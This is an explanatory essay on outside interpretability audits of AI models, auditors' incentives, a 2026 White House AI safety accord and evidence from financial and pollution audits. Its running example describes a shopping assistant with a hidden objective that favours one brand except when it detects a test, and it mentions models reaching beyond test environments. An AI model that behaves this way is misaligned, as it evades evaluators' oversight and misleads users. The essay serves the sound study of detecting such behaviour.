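# Third-party interpretability audits of AI models and the incentives that shape their findings

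## What an outside interpretability audit is and who is involved

In an interpretability audit, an outside party examines an AI model's internal computations to test a stated claim about the model. The claim might be that the model does not deceive its users, or that training did not give it a goal its developer never intended. The auditor records the numbers the model computes as it runs, tries to work out what they represent, and alters some of them to see how the output changes. These methods come from interpretability research, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. The word "audit" comes from accounting. In both fields, the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor, which is a well-known problem in accounting.

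Outsiders can also check a model in more familiar ways. In a behavioural evaluation, they send the model a large set of inputs and score the outputs. In a procedural review, they examine the company instead, checking, for example, whether it has written safety rules and whether its staff follow them before a release. These checks can give different results from an interpretability audit of the same model.

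Suppose a developer sells a shopping assistant and states that it recommends products on merit alone, but training has gone wrong and the assistant pushes Brand A laptops whenever nothing in the conversation resembles a test. The model has a hidden objective: computations inside it steer its answers towards a result the developer has not disclosed and may not know about. A procedural reviewer finds that the company tested for brand bias on schedule and filed the results. A behavioural evaluator asks for ten thousand laptop recommendations, but the questions read like test questions, so the answers are balanced. An interpretability auditor looks inside the model for anything that connects signs of a test with the choice of brand. That mechanism must exist somewhere in the network even when the outputs look balanced, but the auditor may not find it.

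Behavioural evaluation still has an advantage because it measures the outputs users will see and doesn't require a theory of what the model's internal numbers mean. An auditor who finds a Brand A signal inside the assistant also has to examine its outputs to show that the signal changes recommendations.

### The tools

A language model's weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations are the temporary numbers it computes for a particular input. The model splits text into short pieces called tokens, and at each successive layer it computes a vector h, a list of some thousands of numbers, for each token. Each layer takes these vectors as input and adds to them, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and the entries of h have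 no labels showing what they represent.

A probe is the simplest way to attach a meaning to a model's internal activations. The auditor collects a few thousand passages, half about Brand A laptops and half about other makes, runs the model on them and saves h, the vector of activations at one layer. The auditor then fits a small classifier, score = w·h + b, where w holds one learned number for each entry of h and b is a constant. A positive score means "Brand A". If the classifier also works on passages that weren't used to fit it, then information about the maker is present at that layer. This is weak evidence of bias, because any competent shopping assistant has to represent who makes a laptop, so the same probe would succeed on an honest model. A probe for biased recommendations would be more useful, but fitting one requires examples already known to be biased, and the auditor doesn't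 have these when the model's objective is hidden.

Sparse autoencoders let the auditor search without knowing in advance what to look for. A single entry of h usually takes part in many unrelated concepts, and a common working assumption is that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, with many more directions than entries. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum:

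h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

The d's are fixed directions and the a's measure how strongly each one is present. Training penalises reconstruction error and the use of many components at once, so only a small fraction of the a's are nonzero on any given token. The auditor reads the passages on which one component is most active and names the component, for example "laptop prices" or, with luck, "promoting Brand A". The name is a guess by a person or another model. The reconstruction is also inexact, and some of what the network computes is missing from the list.

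Steering changes a model's activations rather than just reading them. The auditor takes a direction v, from a probe or an autoencoder, and adds a multiple of it while the model runs, so that the activation h becomes h + αv. If the share of Brand A recommendations rises as α increases and drops as α falls below zero, the direction influences the choice. This does not show that the model uses the direction this way without steering, because almost any model will produce text about Brand A if the auditor adds a large enough multiple of a "Brand A" direction to its activations.

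In circuit tracing, an auditor tries to follow the whole path from a model's input to its output. The auditor first maps which components feed which others, often using a simplified stand-in for the network in which those contributions are easy to calculate. This map is a hypothesis, which the auditor tests with causal interventions on the original model. One common intervention uses two prompts that differ in a single respect. For example, an ordinary customer asks for a laptop in one prompt, and in the other the same request follows a line stating that a consumer group is testing the assistant. Suppose the model picks Brand A 80% of the time for the customer and 30% for the consumer group. The auditor copies one component's activation from the consumer-group run into the customer run and changes nothing else. If Brand A's share falls from 80% to 35%, the change has reproduced 45 of the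 50 points of difference, and that component is a good candidate for the place where signs of a test switch off the bias.

This comes much closer to evidence of a hidden objective than a probe does. But the combined effect of several interventions may differ from the sum of their separate effects, because other components may compensate for the altered one. The experiment also began with two prompts written by someone who already had the right hunch. To study how often auditors succeed without such a hunch, researchers deliberately plant flaws in models.

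### Access, parties and decisions

None of these tools works through a chat window. Black-box access lets an auditor only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, which is enough for a behavioural evaluation. White-box access lets an auditor inspect or alter the weights and activations. Many arrangements fall between the two. For example, a developer can supply activations from only a few layers, provide an earlier version of the model, or have its own staff run the auditor's code and return the results. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside the developer with some of the access its employees have. This person may learn things that no tool would show, such as when an engineer mentions that Brand A supplied part of the training data.

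Developers have a legitimate reason to limit auditors' access to their models, since anyone who copies the weights has copied the product. Limiting access also makes an auditor less likely to find something embarrassing, and an outsider will struggle to tell which of these motives decided how much access the developer gave.

Besides the developer and the auditor, an audit involves a commissioner, who selects the auditor, pays it and agrees the terms of the audit. The commissioner is often the developer, but it could be a regulator, an insurer or a large customer. An audit also involves the people who rely on its report. For the shopping assistant, they might be a retailer deciding whether to put the assistant on its website, and the retailer's customers, who will probably never hear about the audit.

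Commissioning means choosing the auditor and setting its terms, including its pay and who may dismiss it. Scoping sets the exact claim to be examined, the version of the model, the auditor's access, the time allowed and what the auditor may publish. If the scope were "brand bias in response to the developer's standard test questions", the biased assistant would pass the audit even if everyone involved were honest. Checking is how others find out whether the auditor looked properly and reported accurately. They can repeat part of the work, which is called a back-check, or run a planted-flaw test, in which they train a copy of the assistant to favour Brand B, give it to the auditor and see whether the auditor notices.

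### What a clean report can mean

Checking an interpretability audit matters because readers can seldom do it themselves. Economists use the term credence good for a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it, and these audits are a fairly pure case. Repeating the work requires scarce specialists and white-box access, which readers lack unless the developer has published the weights. Experience is also slow to reveal a bad audit. If an audit misses a model's bias towards Brand A, the bias might show up only years later in someone's sales figures, if at all.

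Readers can conclude little from a clean report, meaning one that states that the auditor found no material problem. The model may be sound, or it may have a flaw that the audit's method was too weak to detect, that was outside the audit's scope, or that the auditor found but left out of the report.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose one model in ten of this type has a hidden objective, and that auditors never report one that does not exist. Let s be the chance that the scope covers the circumstances in which the objective operates, m the chance that the method then finds it, and r the chance that the auditor reports what it found. A hidden objective reaches the report with probability smr. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model is flawed despite a clean report is

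0.1(1 − smr) / [0.1(1 − smr) + 0.9]

If smr is 0.9, the clean report cuts the reader's estimate from 10% to about 1%. If s is 0.8, m is 0.5 and r is 0.9, the product is 0.36 and the estimate falls only to 6.6%. If the scope leaves out ordinary customer conversations, s is zero and the estimate stays at 10%. All three reports could contain the same sentence, "we found no evidence of a hidden objective". Whoever commissions the audit influences all three quantities. Pay most clearly affects r, though an auditor who would rather not find anything can also lower m by stopping early.

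### The White House accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for artificial intelligence in general. By then, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models under test reached beyond their test environments.

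The accord commits each company to four layers of controls and audits. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outsider checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from all three. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" that makes "independent assessments of whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

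Under this wording, the auditor examines the company's controls, and the model only indirectly. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers both accountants and interpretability researchers. An accountant could satisfy the clause by confirming that the shopping assistant's developer ran its brand-bias test before every release and acted on the results, without looking at the model's activations. A team of interpretability researchers could satisfy it by testing whether the developer's own probe for biased recommendations detects any.

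The dates came later. After a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, the White House published a statement under which the companies agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report. The deadline for both is 31 December 2026. If "monitor model safety" describes the auditor's job, that job is bigger than assessing controls, but the phrase could equally describe only the internal team's. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, applies it to the auditors in the headline and to the internal team in a table of the deadlines.

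The companies also promised a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December and minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have the board committees meet by the same January date. A company can therefore keep to the timetable and hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

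All of this is voluntary. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found that the White House had announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and expressed doubt about outside inspection, telling reporters, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." The signatories allow that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

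The accord does not specify who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, omissions that Desai (2026) criticises in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai also warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but anyone can check the omissions against the accord's wording. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, complains more broadly that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

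The external auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers also requires anyone to show the report to outsiders. Yet the signatories expect the arrangement to give confidence to customers and the public as well as to the companies themselves. For now, each developer commissions its own audit, and the contracts it signs by 31 December will determine what its auditor may access and who may read the report.

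## Theory: why the way an auditor is paid can change what it reports

An audit protects its readers only if the auditor finds the flaw and then reports it. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the probability, in the market's judgement, that an auditor will do both. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count this among the two most cited definitions in accounting research. As a formula it is

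quality = d × r

where d is the chance that the auditor finds a flaw that exists (s × m in the earlier calculation) and r is again the chance that it reports what it found.

Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 models, 100 of which have a hidden objective. It detects 60 of those 100 and never raises a false alarm. If it reports all 60, the other 940 models get clean reports, and 40 of them (about 4.3%) have a hidden objective. If it reports only half of what it finds, 970 models get clean reports, and 70 of them (about 7.2%) have one. A clean report therefore lowers a reader's initial 10% estimate that a model has a hidden objective about half as much in the second case as in the first.

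An auditor that found only 30% of flaws and reported every one would produce the same 7.2%. Readers have to guess d and r, and *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) argues that they base their guesses on the audit firm's name. If the name leads them to assume that r is 1 when it is 0.5, they will rely on a figure of 4.3% when the true figure is 7.2%.

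### Low-balling and quasi-rents

DeAngelo's *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation*, also from 1981, gives a financial reason for r to fall below 1. As Barua, Lennox and Raghunandan (2019) explain in *Are audit fees discounted in initial year audit engagements?*, the argument assumes that auditors compete perfectly for clients and that a company bears a cost when it changes auditor.

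Suppose an interpretability auditor spends $160,000 on its first year with a developer, because it must adapt its tools to the model and learn how the developer trains it, and $100,000 on each of the next four years. A rival that took over after the first year would have to repeat the start-up work, so the remaining four years would cost it $160,000 + 3 × $100,000 = $460,000. The incumbent can therefore charge $115,000 a year, a total of $460,000, and no rival can profitably undercut it. In each of those years, the incumbent earns $15,000 more than the work costs. This $15,000 is its quasi-rent, the yearly profit above its avoidable costs that it would lose if the developer dismissed it.

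Everyone bidding for the first audit knows that the winner can expect those four payments of 15. An auditor that bid the full 160 would lose to one that bid 150 and still made money over five years. Ignoring interest, auditors lower their bids until the expected profit is gone, at 160 − 60 = 100, a practice accountants call low-balling.

| Year | Cost | Fee | Profit | Quasi-rents still to come at year's end |
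|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 100 | −60 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 115 | 15 | 45 |
| 3 | 100 | 115 | 15 | 30 |
| 4 | 100 | 115 | 15 | 15 |
| 5 | 100 | 115 | 15 | 0 |

Regulators have long worried that an auditor that charges a low first fee will go easy on its client so that it can stay and win back the 60 it gave up. DeAngelo's answer was that a rational auditor ignores this sunk cost, because the 60 is lost whatever it reports next. The 60 in future quasi-rents is different, because an unwelcome report can still cost the auditor that money.

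The first-year discount and the amount at risk are easy to confuse because they are equal in this example. A ban on bids below cost would remove only the discount, by raising the first fee to 160. Later fees could stay at 115, because rivals would still face the start-up work, so an unwelcome report in the first year would still put the same 60 at risk. A five-year contract that the developer couldn't cancel would remove that risk but leave the discount in place. China's finance ministry nonetheless issued rules against first-year discounts in 2010, according to Barua and colleagues.

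Regulators also fear that an auditor paid a low fee will skip necessary work, which would lower d. But under any fixed fee, the auditor keeps whatever it saves by stopping early, and it saves the same amount whether the fee is 100 or 160.

Simunic and Stein objected to DeAngelo's model because nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall much after the first year. Barua and colleagues cite a 1999 model by Chan in which auditors compete on specialisation as well as price, and so may not need to discount. They also argue that the discounts in published fee data are an artefact of part-year billing. *A Multiperiod Model and Experimental Evidence of Independence and "Lowballing"* explains low first bids by what the incumbent auditor knows about its client, without relying on switching costs.

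These objections matter more for the first bid than for the auditor's independence, because an auditor that never offers a discount can still have future profits to lose. Interpretability auditors are specialists, so Chan's version may describe them better than DeAngelo's. They are also scarce, and a developer that can't find a replacement has little to threaten its auditor with. But if the developer only has to hire an "auditor or evaluator", as under the White House accord, it can replace an interpretability team with an accounting firm.

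### What an AI auditor stands to lose

In the example, the quasi-rent is a margin on fees, but an interpretability auditor may care more about other things the developer can withhold. So even a university group or charity that charges nothing may have a lot to lose.

Continued access comes closest to DeAngelo's quasi-rent. Researchers who have learned to work with a developer's unreleased models can publish results that their competitors can't, and they lose that advantage when the access ends. Prestige works similarly. A young firm named in the safety report for a famous model can use the mention to recruit staff and raise money, so it will want to be named again.

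Some interpretability firms may also want to sell the developer software. A similar incentive exists in accounting, where *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) lists cross-selling other services among the reasons an auditor might offer a cheap audit. If the software earns more than the audit, the auditor's future profit from the developer is much larger than the profit from the audit contract alone.

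A possible acquisition could outweigh all of this. Suppose the auditor's founders see a 2% chance that the developer will buy their company for $20 million. That chance is worth $400,000 to them, nearly seven times the quasi-rents in the table. It isn't yearly income, but the founders could also lose it by annoying the developer. An employee of the auditor who hopes to work for the developer in two years could lose that chance the same way.

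In *Both eyes open* (Journal of Physics: Complexity), Bova (2024) asks whether start-ups that audit AI could avoid buyouts by AI companies, and expects these companies to pay more to auditors they think will judge them favourably. But Bova also says that a developer may pay extra for a prestigious auditor if a more reliable evaluation would win over users.

### Other clients, reputation and lawsuits

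An auditor that hides a finding to please one client puts its other business at risk. DeAngelo treated the quasi-rents from those other clients as a bond that the auditor would forfeit if anyone exposed the concealment, and concluded that large audit firms, which have more to lose, should be more independent than small ones.

The comparison fits in one line. Let p be the amount by which reporting a flaw raises the chance of dismissal, Q the future profit from this client, q the chance that a hidden finding later comes to light, and B everything the auditor would then lose. Hiding the flaw pays if

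p × Q > q × B

Suppose reporting raises the chance of dismissal by 50 percentage points and Q is 60, as in the table. Reporting then costs the auditor 30 on average. Suppose also that hidden findings come to light 5% of the time, and that the auditor then loses all its other clients, each also worth 60. An auditor with two other clients loses an average of 0.05 × 120 = 6 by keeping quiet, so it does better by not reporting. With twenty other clients, keeping quiet loses it 60 on average, so it does better by reporting. The two losses are equal when the auditor has ten other clients.

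Few AI auditors could find ten clients of this size among frontier developers. An auditor that worked for all six signatories of the White House accord would have five other clients, so it would risk 15, half of what it would need to risk. It could add smaller clients, but their quasi-rents would probably be smaller too.

The size of the firm also does little to protect the person who signs the report from pressure to keep a client. Moore and colleagues note that an audit partner's career can depend heavily on one account, even when the firm could easily do without it. Losing a very large client would hurt more, but missing a problem there would also attract more lawsuits and attention. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found that auditors reported more conservatively on their larger clients, which suggests that the fear of lawsuits and attention can outweigh the fear of losing the client.

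Reputation depends on q, which may be very small when flaws take years to surface. Even if a hidden objective were discovered, the auditor could say its methods had missed it, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise. DeAngelo's bond also depends on clients leaving an auditor once it is known to cheat. Clients have reason to leave if their own investors or customers stop trusting the auditor's reports, but a developer that only needs to show it hired an auditor might prefer to stay.

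*The Auditor's Slippery Slope* presents a two-period game in which concern for reputation, the auditor's only motive, leads it to misreport in some circumstances. A similar problem could arise in AI audits if an auditor gave a model a clean report in March, then used better tools in September and found a hidden objective that had been there all along. To report it, the auditor would have to admit that the March report was wrong.

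Liability raises B, because the auditor would owe damages as well as lose clients. Moore and colleagues doubt that this outweighs the immediate pull of a client relationship. Courts act late and only in the worst cases, and a 1995 American law reduced accounting firms' exposure by making each defendant liable only for its own share of the damage. In a case against an interpretability auditor, the court would also have to decide what a competent auditor should have found.

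*Low balling, legal liability and auditor independence* models an auditor that works for a principal, such as a company's shareholders, and might take a side payment from the managers it monitors. In this model, low-balling can substitute for legal liability and make the auditor more independent. This seems to contradict DeAngelo, but the difference may lie in who can take away the auditor's future profits. Those profits give the auditor a reason to be honest with the people who rely on its report if they control its reappointment, but a reason to protect the managers if the managers control it.

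### Bias without intent

The explanations so far assume that the auditor knows about the flaw and weighs the consequences of reporting it. Moore and colleagues think this kind of calculation is the exception. In their alternative account, which they call moral seduction, pressures to favour the client build up gradually, and most professionals who give in to them sincerely believe they are being objective.

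A large body of psychological research has found that people with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and scrutinise the rest more harshly, without noticing that they do so. Professionals show the same biases as everyone else. People are also readier to approve a slanted proposal from someone else than to make one themselves, and a financial auditor's job is to approve or reject accounts that the client has prepared. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman found that people's private judgements matched their biased public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said publicly.

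Moore and colleagues describe, year by year, how an auditor like Arthur Andersen could have come to approve the books of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. In the first year, the auditor lets a borderline practice pass. In the second, the client goes slightly over the line, and objecting would call the first year's decision into question. In the third, the auditor endorses a clear violation and hopes that the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and client are covering up the violations together. Moore and colleagues present this as a hypothesis about Enron, but it points to a weakness in the argument that a first-year discount is a sunk cost. A rational auditor would ignore past losses, but people often become more committed to a course because of what they have already put into it.

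Interpretability audits involve many judgments that this kind of bias can affect. An auditor examining the shopping assistant that secretly favours Brand A laptops might find a component that is active both on passages about laptop prices and on passages that praise Brand A. It could label the component "laptop prices" and move on, or spend another week testing whether the component drives recommendations. Both choices are defensible. If the developer is friendly and the deadline is close, the auditor may choose the harmless label a little more often. Because it skips the test in those cases, it has no finding to suppress.

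In DeAngelo's formula, this bias lowers d and leaves r at 1. If it cuts detection from 60% to 40%, 6.25% of the models with clean reports are flawed, even though the auditor reports everything it notices. That is most of the damage done by the auditor that deliberately hid half its findings.

Penalties deter deliberate misreporting better than they deter unconscious bias, because people who think they are being fair don't expect to be punished. Bazerman made this point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*. At hearings in 2000, the SEC's commissioners looked for an email or memo that would prove deliberate corruption, and the accounting industry replied that nobody had shown a single audit to be tainted by consulting work. Unconscious bias may leave no such evidence. A repeat audit is more likely to expose it, provided the second auditor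 doesn't depend on the same client.

Moore and colleagues want to change the auditor's situation instead, for example by requiring companies to change audit firms on a fixed schedule. They also want legal protection for internal reviewers who hold auditors to professional standards. Andersen had a group of such reviewers, but the firm's leadership overruled the group's recommendations on Enron.

### A model of how to pay AI auditors

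Bova applies game theory to AI auditing and asks how a government should fund auditors when it can't tell good ones from bad. The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, and the law requires every company to use an auditor. Companies race to bring a new AI capability to market, and skipping safety work makes them faster. A high-quality auditor loses 1 unit of money on its work but catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, which slows that company down. A low-quality auditor breaks even and never catches an unsafe company.

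The companies can see how good their auditor is before they decide how safely to behave, but the government can't. Over time, auditors and companies copy their most successful peers.

Paying every auditor a flat 1.2 doesn't change the incentive to invest in quality, because high-quality auditing costs 1, leaving a high-quality auditor with 0.2 and a low-quality one with 1.2. A bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company caught also fails, and so does a larger one. Companies learn to behave safely when their auditor is good and to cut corners when it isn't, so the good auditor catches nobody and loses the 1 it spent. Auditors then stop investing in quality, and companies become unsafe.

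Bova's alternative is to pay every auditor 1.2 in advance and take the money back from any that lets an unsafe company through undetected. Facing companies that adapt in this way, the good auditor keeps its payment and ends up with 0.2, while the bad one loses its payment and ends up with 0. Good auditing is now more profitable than bad auditing, and it deters unsafe behaviour even when there is nothing to catch. However, the system breaks down if bounties make up just 20% of the payments.

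Some auditors return to low-effort work even under the clawback, and when the risks are low the scheme can slow companies down for little benefit. It also works less well with about ten AI companies than with fifty, which is a drawback because there are so few frontier developers.

More seriously, the model leaves out auditor capture, an auditor's drift towards serving the company it audits. Its auditors report everything they catch, so r is always 1. Bova acknowledges that a company racing for a large prize might offer its auditor more than any government would pay. Under a clawback, the auditor would at least lose its payment whether it hid a finding or missed it.

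In the model, the government also always learns when an auditor has missed something. If it instead learns of a miss with probability v, a low-quality auditor expects to keep 1.2 × (1 − v), and good auditing pays better only if v is above about 83%. More generally, the payment to each auditor has to exceed 1/v times the extra cost of doing the job well. If only one miss in ten comes to light, the payment has to be more than ten times that extra cost. For hidden objectives, the share of misses that come to light could be even lower.

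### What theory leaves open

These models can show that an incentive exists, but not how large it is. Whether an auditor profits from hiding a flaw depends on how often developers dismiss auditors who report one and how often hidden findings are discovered, and this section's figures for both are invented. The models also differ on the direction of an incentive's effect. Reputation makes auditors more honest in DeAngelo's account but can make them misreport in *The Auditor's Slippery Slope*, and low-balling can strengthen or weaken independence depending on who can dismiss the auditor.

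Moore and colleagues concede that there is only indirect evidence on whether clients' power to hire and fire auditors lowers audit quality. Scholars who accept this still disagree about how to respond. Nelson, replying to them, wanted to trust the profession and collect more data before any reform. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, answered that doing nothing was riskier, and that the auditing industry had used arguments like Nelson's to defend a system from which auditors profit.

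## Experiments that changed how auditors were chosen and paid

Seven years after that exchange, a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provided more direct evidence. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed who chose and paid the auditors at about half of 473 industrial plants, then sent other engineers to repeat the auditors' measurements. Measuring smoke and waste water is far simpler than examining a neural network, but Gujarat's auditors were in much the same commercial position as an AI auditor hired by a developer.

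### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire an environmental auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and sends its report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. On paper, the safeguards were strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees, and the regulator could disqualify any that filed false reports. No audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row, so the system already had the compulsory rotation that Moore, Tetlock and colleagues recommended for financial auditing.

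Many auditors charged too little to have been taking all the required measurements. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, but plants that hired their own auditor paid about 24,000 on average. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review.

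Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues randomly selected 233 of the 473 plants for a new system in 2009 and 2010. The other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid that auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited plants of this class, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. Half of these back-checks took place within ten days of the audit. The auditors knew back-checks were possible but not where they would happen.

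In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. For each pollutant, they divided the difference between the auditor's reading and the back-check by the usual spread of readings, then averaged the results into one score per auditor. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

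The researchers estimated that taking and analysing the samples cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping the work, so the 21,000-rupee rise in the average fee did not cover the extra cost.

### What the auditors reported and what the plants emitted

To find out how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the engineering colleges also back-checked a sample of the plants that hired their own auditors, without warning those auditors. For particulates, the soot and dust from a plant's boiler, the auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit and put 73% between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

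The back-checks found more very clean plants than the auditors did, which would be expected if auditors made up safe numbers for the cleanest plants as well as the dirtiest. Plants knew the audit dates in advance and could have run their cleaning equipment for the day, but that could explain only why the auditors' readings were lower. If plants had aimed to come in just under the limit, the back-check readings would have clustered there too.

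The pattern held across all the pollutants. The percentages below follow from the researchers' estimates for the last season of the experiment.

| Share of pollution readings | Plants hiring their own auditor | Plants in the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |
| Just under the limit, according to auditors | 37% | 18% |
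| Just under the limit, according to back-checks | 10% | 9% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. About 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison. After adjusting for the kinds of plant that failed to file, the reduction was still 19 percentage points.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the difference in average pollution to 0.11, because a few readings at plants outside the new system were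 extremely high, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were real.

The dirtiest plants responded most because they faced harsher penalties. Closure warnings and orders to cut off utilities made up less than 10% of the regulator's actions when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but more than 70% when it exceeded ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. 3ie, a development organisation that helped fund the study, reported that the regulator was responding by changing its rules to make audits independent.

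### Which part of the reform worked

Every plant in the new system got all four changes, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most. The sample was too small to test each one separately, and Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or hand some of it back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business, even with back-checks. An auditor assigned at the old price could not afford to do the work.

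Several audit firms worked under both systems in the same year (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second), so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. A firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system than at its other plants, compared with a difference of 15 points across all firms. This rules out the explanation that more honest firms volunteered. It also rules out firms having more money or knowing that researchers were watching them, since either would have improved their work at the other plants too.

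This within-firm result is less certain when the researchers measure honesty by the gap between each reading and its back-check. The new system then closes 0.15 of a 0.30 standard deviation gap, and an effect that large would occur by chance about 12% of the time. There is still strong evidence that these firms knew how to measure pollution and that whether they reported it depended on the terms of the job.

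The accuracy bonus seems to have added to the effect of the other changes. Auditors in the new system were already reporting higher pollution in the first year, so the other changes must have had some effect on their own. Their readings then drifted down as the plants became cleaner, but jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began at the start of the second year. Plants outside the new system showed no such jump. This part of the evidence isn't experimental, however, because the bonus reached every auditor in the new system at once. The researchers also drew a new allocation of auditors at that point, so the bonus wasn't the only change.

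Weaker evidence suggests that back-checks have an effect of their own. Late in the experiment, auditors that had recently been back-checked reported more accurately at plants outside the new system, perhaps because they realised they could be checked there too.

### Choosing an auditor and paying it

*Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits* describes a laboratory experiment that separates two changes Gujarat made together, to who chose the auditor and who paid. Some participants played firms, which were secretly good or bad. Others played auditors, who saw imperfect evidence about a firm and reported which type it was. In one version the firm chose and paid its auditor, in another it only paid, and in a third it did neither.

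In Pensamiento and Valdés's *Online Appendix to “Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits”*, auditors gave favourable reports 74% of the time when the firm chose and paid them, 60% when it only paid them and 64% when it did neither. A second study found a smaller difference (69%, 64% and 62%), which was statistically significant only after adjustment for differences between the participants. The difference in the second study was larger when the evidence pointed to a bad firm. Auditors still called such a firm good 42% of the time if it had chosen them, compared with about 20% otherwise.

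Firms that could choose their auditor preferred auditors with a record of favourable reports, as Gujarat's plants presumably did. Being paid by the firm made no detectable difference on its own, which suggests that developers could keep paying for their audits if someone else chose the auditor. But participants were given their evidence, so the experiment didn't test whether payment affects how hard an auditor looks for it, which may be the larger risk in an interpretability audit.

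### Bias in professional judgement

The auditors in that experiment did not think better of the firms that had chosen them. Pensamiento and Valdés attribute the auditors' leniency to a feeling that they owed the firm something. By contrast, Moore and colleagues found in the 2010 experiments on conflict of interest that people's beliefs shifted as well.

In one experiment, 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms considered five problems in which the rules were unclear. In one problem, a company paid $200 million for a failing football team whose debts exceeded its assets by $12 million, and recorded the $212 million difference as a lasting asset. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, and the second group 21%.

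The gap is modest, but a few words on a page produced it, with no real client or fee at stake. The auditors also had reasons to be careful, since they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, and had just signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". When they worked out their own figures for each problem, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

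In a second experiment, members of the public acted as agents for the buyer or seller of a small company. After advising their clients, the agents privately gave the experimenters an estimate of the company's value and earned a bonus if it was close to an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' valuation.

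How the agents were paid did not significantly affect these private estimates. Agents were biased whether they received a flat fee, shared in their client's gains or hoped for future business. A third experiment, in which everyone got a flat fee, found the same bias, and it was not significantly weaker among agents who never met their client. These experiments were small, with 56 agents spread over six conditions in each, so they could have missed a moderate effect of pay.

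In Gujarat, new terms removed most of the bias, and two differences may explain the contrast with this result. The value of a company is much more open to interpretation than a meter reading. The agents on a flat fee also still had a client to serve, whereas an auditor assigned to a plant in Gujarat had no need to please it. If the second difference is the important one, a fixed fee will do little to reduce bias in an auditor that still sees the developer as its client.

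### Audit markets in the laboratory

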